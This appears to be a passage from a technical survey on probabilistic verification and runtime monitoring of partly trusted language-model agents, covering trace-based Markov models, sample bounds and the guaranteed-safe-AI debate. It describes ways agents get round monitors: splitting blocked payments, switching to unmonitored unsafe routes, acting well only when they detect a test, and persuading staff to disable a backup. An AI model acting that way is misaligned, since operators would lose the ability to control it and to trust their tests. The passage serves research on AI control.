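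The requirement rules out a range of 0 to 0.95 for p, so the modeller of a partly trusted agent has to assume that the agent helps at least occasionally. Replacing 0 with a tiny lower bound changes the value only slightly if there is a deadline, but it can decide the result if there isn't. Suppose an operator keeps asking an agent to release a locked file, and the agent agrees each time with a probability between 0.001 and 0.999. The worst-case probability that the agent eventually releases the file is 1. If the lower bound were 0, the agent could refuse every time, and the worst-case probability would be 0. A modeller who chose 0.001 just to satisfy the requirement has therefore assumed that the agent will eventually release the file, which is what the proof was supposed to show.

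The requirement also means that an action with probability zero in one game of the set has probability zero in all of them. Suppose the agent can delete the operator's files, which always makes the task fail. It has never done so, and the model gives this action probability 0. The guarantee of 0.7625 then doesn't account for deletion, and if the agent deletes the files every time, delegating never succeeds. Widening the other intervals doesn't change this, and He and Parker did not widen probabilities of 0 and 1 in their benchmarks. Learning the intervals from samples doesn't solve the problem either. In *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), He and Parker assume that the support is known before learning starts.

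This gap matters most when the operator doesn't know the agent's motives, because an agent may avoid a harmful action until it has something to gain from it. The modeller could give deletion a probability range of, say, 0.001 to 0.05. If p is still at least 0.75, the guarantee falls only to 0.95 · 0.75 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.7525. But the upper bound of 0.05 needs justification, and the absence of deletions under different incentives is weak evidence for it.

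The modeller can avoid guessing this number by modelling deletion as a player's choice. The shared-support requirement applies only to transitions, so a player can choose an action always or never. If the agent leaves the files alone, whether it helps or diverts can still be a chance event with an uncertain probability. Under this model, the operator has to plan for deletion at every opportunity and would work alone unless they could limit the damage. If a backup keeps the chance of success at 0.72 even after a deletion, delegating guarantees min(0.7625, 0.72) = 0.72, which is better than working alone.

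## Language-model agents modelled from their recorded behaviour

The interval model started from a given range, such as 0.75 to 0.95, for the probability that the agent helps. If the other agent runs on a language model, nobody can read that range from its code, so it is usually estimated from records of what the agent has done, called traces. Researchers have started to turn traces into Markov chains and MDPs that a model checker can analyse.

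### From traces to a Markov chain

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, present a monitor that estimates whether a running agent is heading for an unsafe state. One of their examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has four steps:

1. An expert picks a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. Here they are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed".
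2. The software reduces every moment of a recorded run to the answers. Three facts give at most eight abstract states.
3. It counts how often each abstract state follows each other one, and turns the counts into probabilities.
4. The model checker PRISM computes, for each abstract state, the probability that the run never reaches an unsafe one.

In the stove example, when the agent is in the kitchen and the stove is off, it turns the stove on with a calculated probability of 31/184, or about 0.17. For a rule with a deadline, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light, the software adds a countdown to the state, much like the automaton in LTL synthesis.

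The result is a Markov chain, not an MDP, because each probability combines the agent's decisions with the environment's responses. The opponent model is therefore a fixed random policy, like philosopher 3's, but derived from data.

Counting alone would give probability zero to any transition that never happened in the traces. Wang and colleagues therefore add 1 to the count of every transition the expert considers possible. Suppose an operator in the delegation game has records of 30 delegations, in which the agent helped 27 times, diverted 3 times and never deleted files. The raw frequencies give the earlier success probability of 0.875. If the expert lists deletion as possible, the adjusted probabilities are 28/33 for helping, 4/33 for diverting and 1/33 for deletion, and the success probability falls to 0.83. If the expert doesn't think of deletion, its probability stays at zero. The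 expert's list therefore determines whether deletion gets a nonzero probability, and the 1/33 comes from the added 1 rather than from anything the agent did.

### Warnings and false alarms

While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current abstract state. If this is below a threshold θ, the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. With θ = 0.9, for example, a probability of 0.86 triggers a warning that names the rule and the risky step, so the agent can turn off the stove before it leaves.

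Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated household agent that uses the language model GPT-4o mini.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halts the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halts the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strict threshold, halting prevents most of the harm, but only because it stops most of the work. Warnings are the better compromise, but they change how the agent behaves. The chain describes the agent without warnings, so its probabilities may no longer apply after the first warning.

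The second test used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. That longest warning required θ = 0.7, at which the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. In one of those three, it came 0.01 seconds before, less than the 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for its calculation.

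### How many runs an estimate needs

By Hoeffding's bound, an operator can estimate one probability to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, from

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence this is ln(40)/0.005, or 738 runs. If the agent helps in 90% of them, the operator gets a range of 0.85 to 0.95 for p, and the interval method turns this into a guaranteed success probability of 0.8375. The guarantee now has a confidence level attached, and it assumes that the agent followed the same policy in every run and will keep following it.

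Estimating a whole model takes more data than estimating a single probability. To estimate 20 probabilities to within 0.05 simultaneously, the operator has to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them, which raises the requirement to 1,337 samples for each. If one of these probabilities concerns a state that only one run in a hundred reaches, collecting its samples takes more than 130,000 runs.

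Small errors in single steps can also grow into large errors in the final result. In the earlier example, a system fails or becomes permanently safe with equal, tiny probabilities at each step, so it eventually fails with probability 1/2. If the true chance of failing at each step is twice as high, that probability is 2/3. Wang and colleagues use a sample bound that contains a factor (1.1 · B)², where B measures this amplification. For the driving models, B is between 10⁷ and 10⁸, which makes the bound useless in practice, so they settle for a weaker guarantee there that covers only the property being monitored.

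For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, this weaker guarantee requires 185 to 1,016 traces, while the stronger one requires 530 to 100,000 for the household agent. Wang and colleagues used 30 traces per driving scenario and per household task, which they say is too few to certify the models. By Hoeffding's bound, 30 runs leave a margin of about 0.25 on a single probability. Their experiments are evidence that the alarm is useful, but they do not certify the probabilities it relies on.

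Rare disasters are harder still. After n runs without a bad event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 0.3% for n = 1,000. At that rate, another 1,000 runs contain at least one bad event with probability 95%. An operator who wants to bring the bound down to one in 100,000 needs about 300,000 runs without a single bad event.

### Learning during operation

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates the model while the agent works. The software logs each tool call as a transition, updates its counts, and regularly passes the resulting MDP to the model checker Storm. As a proof of concept, Koohestani connected the software to RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes bugs in programs. The operator can ask for the highest probability that a repair succeeds or the lowest expected number of steps, and can stop a run that seems to be stuck in a loop.

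As in the delegation game, the maximum in such an MDP is calculated as if the agent always chooses well, even if the records show that it nearly always diverts. To predict what the agent will do, the operator should build the agent's recorded action frequencies into the model. Guarding against bad choices requires a game, and Koohestani lists stochastic games and PRISM-games as future work.

Continuous learning also reacts slowly if old records count as much as new ones. If an agent helps in 900 of 1,000 delegations and then diverts every time, the estimate of p takes another 350 delegations to fall to 2/3, the point at which the operator should stop delegating. An estimate from only the last 100 delegations reaches 2/3 after about 26, but 100 samples leave a margin of error of 0.14.

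### Asking the model directly

An operator with access to the language model itself can avoid sampling. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) build a Markov chain from the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). At each step, their tool follows the most likely tokens until they cover a chosen share of the probability, and puts everything else into a single end state. This works only for short texts. If the tool covers 90% at every step, then after ten tokens it covers 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the total probability, and the property being checked could hold or fail in the other 65%.

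*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) works with actions instead of tokens. The user supplies an MDP of the environment, and the tool checks the language model's policy in it. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) similarly checks several trained agents in a turn-based stochastic game, by querying their policies in each state that play can reach. Checking a small battle from the video game Pokémon, with 213 such states, took 14 seconds, but the check of a full-size battle didn't finish within 24 hours.

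Gross's tool replaces an agent that randomises with one that always takes its most likely action. In the delegation game, it would model an agent that helps 90% of the time as one that always helps, and return 0.95 instead of 0.875. This leaves out the times the agent doesn't help, the behaviour that worries the operator of a partly trusted agent.

### Risk bounds without independence

A monitor can also check only the action the agent has just proposed, without predicting what the agent will do. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues calculate the probability that such an action breaks a policy when the uncertainty lies in the tools that inspect and clean the data (*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, 2026). In their example, an agent removes sensitive content from file A, combines the result with file B, and proposes to send it to an outside company. File A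 is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1.

If these events are independent, the message leaks something sensitive with probability

0.9 · 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.9 · 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.272.

But the redaction may fail precisely when file A is sensitive, which raises the probability of a leak from A to 0.1. If these failures also occur only when file B is harmless, the two risks never overlap, and the total probability is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, the highest consistent with the three figures. A monitor that blocks at 30% stops the message under this calculation but not under the other.

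The exact worst case is a linear program with one unknown for every combination of facts, so its size doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a smaller problem that tracks only single facts and pairs. Its answer may be too high but is never too low. On one set of recorded shell commands, with a threshold of 0.2, their method blocked the same actions as the exact calculation, taking about 0.2 seconds per check. A sampler that assumes independence blocked only 60% of them. These scores measure agreement with the exact bound, not with real leaks, because the researchers generated the probabilities at random. They also left out tasks too large for the exact calculation.

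The bound gets weaker as runs get longer. If an agent combines 50 files, each sensitive with probability 0.02, the worst-case risk is 1, although the risk would be 0.64 if the files were independent. The method also assumes that nobody can influence the tools' failure rates, which is false if the agent learns which wording gets past a detector.

Work of this kind is still rare. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Only one, ProbGuard, had a probabilistic basis, while 13 were based on temporal logic. That count is a little low, because repeating the search turned up AgentGuard and nine other studies that the original search should have found.

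### Why more samples do not settle the matter

Sampling works if the agent continues to behave as it did in the traces, but an agent with its own interests may have reasons to behave differently.

A language-model agent may change what it proposes next when a monitor blocks one of its actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that, in this case, traces of the unmonitored agent need not reveal how it behaves under the monitor. Suppose two agents each attempt a forbidden payment in 2% of their runs. When a monitor blocks the payment, one agent gives up and the other splits it into smaller payments that the monitor allows. Their unmonitored traces look the same, so the operator couldn't tell which agent they have even from a million of them.

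There is some evidence that agents find ways round a controller. In an experiment by Dantas and colleagues with agents that use tools to carry out transactions, a monitor stopped 94% of the unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks correctly and without a violation, because they switched to unsafe routes that the monitor didn't block. This is a single study, and an agent needs no motive beyond finishing the task to find another route. The operator can collect new traces with the controller in place, but if the operator then changes the controller because of them, those traces are out of date too.

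The agent's behaviour may also change after an update. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) measured how often different models cooperate in games. The rate fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for its later GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. An operator who had measured GPT-4o Mini's rate to within five percentage points and assumed it still held for GPT-5 Mini would have overestimated the newer model's cooperation by about 44 points.

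Finally, the agent may act differently when it suspects a test. Suppose an agent recognises 99% of tests and helps in those, but diverts whenever it believes the task is real. Testing would give p = 0.99 and a predicted success probability of 0.94, but the probability in real use would be 0.2. More tests would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. A change of circumstances can trigger such a switch. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, when the other player could no longer retaliate.

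### Do language models play equilibria?

If past behaviour is an unreliable guide, the operator could instead reason from the agent's incentives and assume that it plays an equilibrium. Affonso tested this assumption on 25 models from seven developers, using 38 games and 51,906 trials. The models played against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit for tat.

One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets 0. Defecting is better in the last round whatever the other player does, so cooperating in the round before can't be rewarded with cooperation in the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Backward induction therefore predicts that neither player ever cooperates.

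| Model | Overall cooperation | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | below 2.7% |

GPT-5 Nano's play is close to the prediction. Gemini 3 Pro's play resembles a different equilibrium, in which players are unsure of each other's type and benefit from building a reputation and exploiting it at the end. Claude Opus 4.6's play fits neither the prediction nor this equilibrium.

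The models behaved much more alike in purely competitive games. In matching pennies, which has the same structure as auditing one of two logs, they played close to the equilibrium. The assumption is therefore most reliable where interests are opposed, and worst-case synthesis would be enough there without it. It is least reliable where interests partly overlap, as the operator's and the agent's do.

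A model that cooperates in the last round may still be rational, because the model may care about more than its own points. Suppose a player values each point the other player gets as much as w points of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w. If w is at least 2/3, cooperating is best in both cases, and permanent cooperation is an equilibrium. But the operator would then have to know w, which can't be worked out from the rules of the game and may change with the next version of the model.

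Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, also find cooperation instead of Nash play. The agents tried to maximise the total payoff when the prompt covered several rounds and made clear that one player's gain need not be the other's loss. An opponent model built from the payoff table alone would miss this effect of the prompt.

By contrast, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that agents eventually come close to Nash play in infinitely repeated games if they learn to predict their opponents and to respond well to those predictions. Their initial beliefs must not rule out how the others actually play. Simulations of five repeated games with Qwen 3.5-27B agreed with the theory. Kang embedded the model in a procedure that samples a guess about the opponent's strategy and then looks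 for a good response to it. The theorem describes long-run play, so it doesn't cover the first hundred tasks. It also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents approach, and the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has some equilibria with lasting cooperation and others with permanent defection.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

There is also a wider dispute about whether anyone can model an AI agent and its surroundings well enough for a proof to matter. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach uses a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in that model. In controller synthesis, these are the stochastic game, the temporal formula and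 the model checker.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's co-authors, answers objections and names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the main critics. The sharpest disagreement in the comments is about over-approximation. A model over-approximates a system if it allows everything the system can do, and possibly more, so any guarantee for the model also holds for the system. One commenter calls it "risible" to claim that such models are feasible without being so broad that they prove nothing. The same exchange includes a challenge to show how to over-approximate human psychology.

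The delegation game shows why this is difficult. A backup that keeps the chance of success at 0.72 makes it worthwhile to delegate even to an agent that may delete files. But the agent might be able to persuade an employee to switch the backup off, and a model that leaves this out isn't an over-approximation. Letting any message persuade anybody would make the model an over-approximation, but delegating would then guarantee nothing, and the operator would go back to working alone. To get a useful guarantee from delegating, the operator would need a reliable account of which messages persuade which people.

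Agustín Martínez-Suñé, defending the proposal, replies that it doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow some probability of harm. This answers critics who think the proposal promises certainty, but not the objection about the model, since a proof that harm has a probability of at most 1% also relies on the model being right. The specification is a weak point too. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

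The two sides are closer on narrow systems. A commenter who considers most of the programme immature still thinks AI could help make software more secure. Ray counts today's guardrails for AI agents as guaranteed safe AI, while Dantas and colleagues find that none of them gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. If a payment system refuses every transfer above a daily limit, it is possible to give a proof that holds for any agent. That proof requires a correct model of the payment system and of every other way to move the money, but not of what the agent wants.
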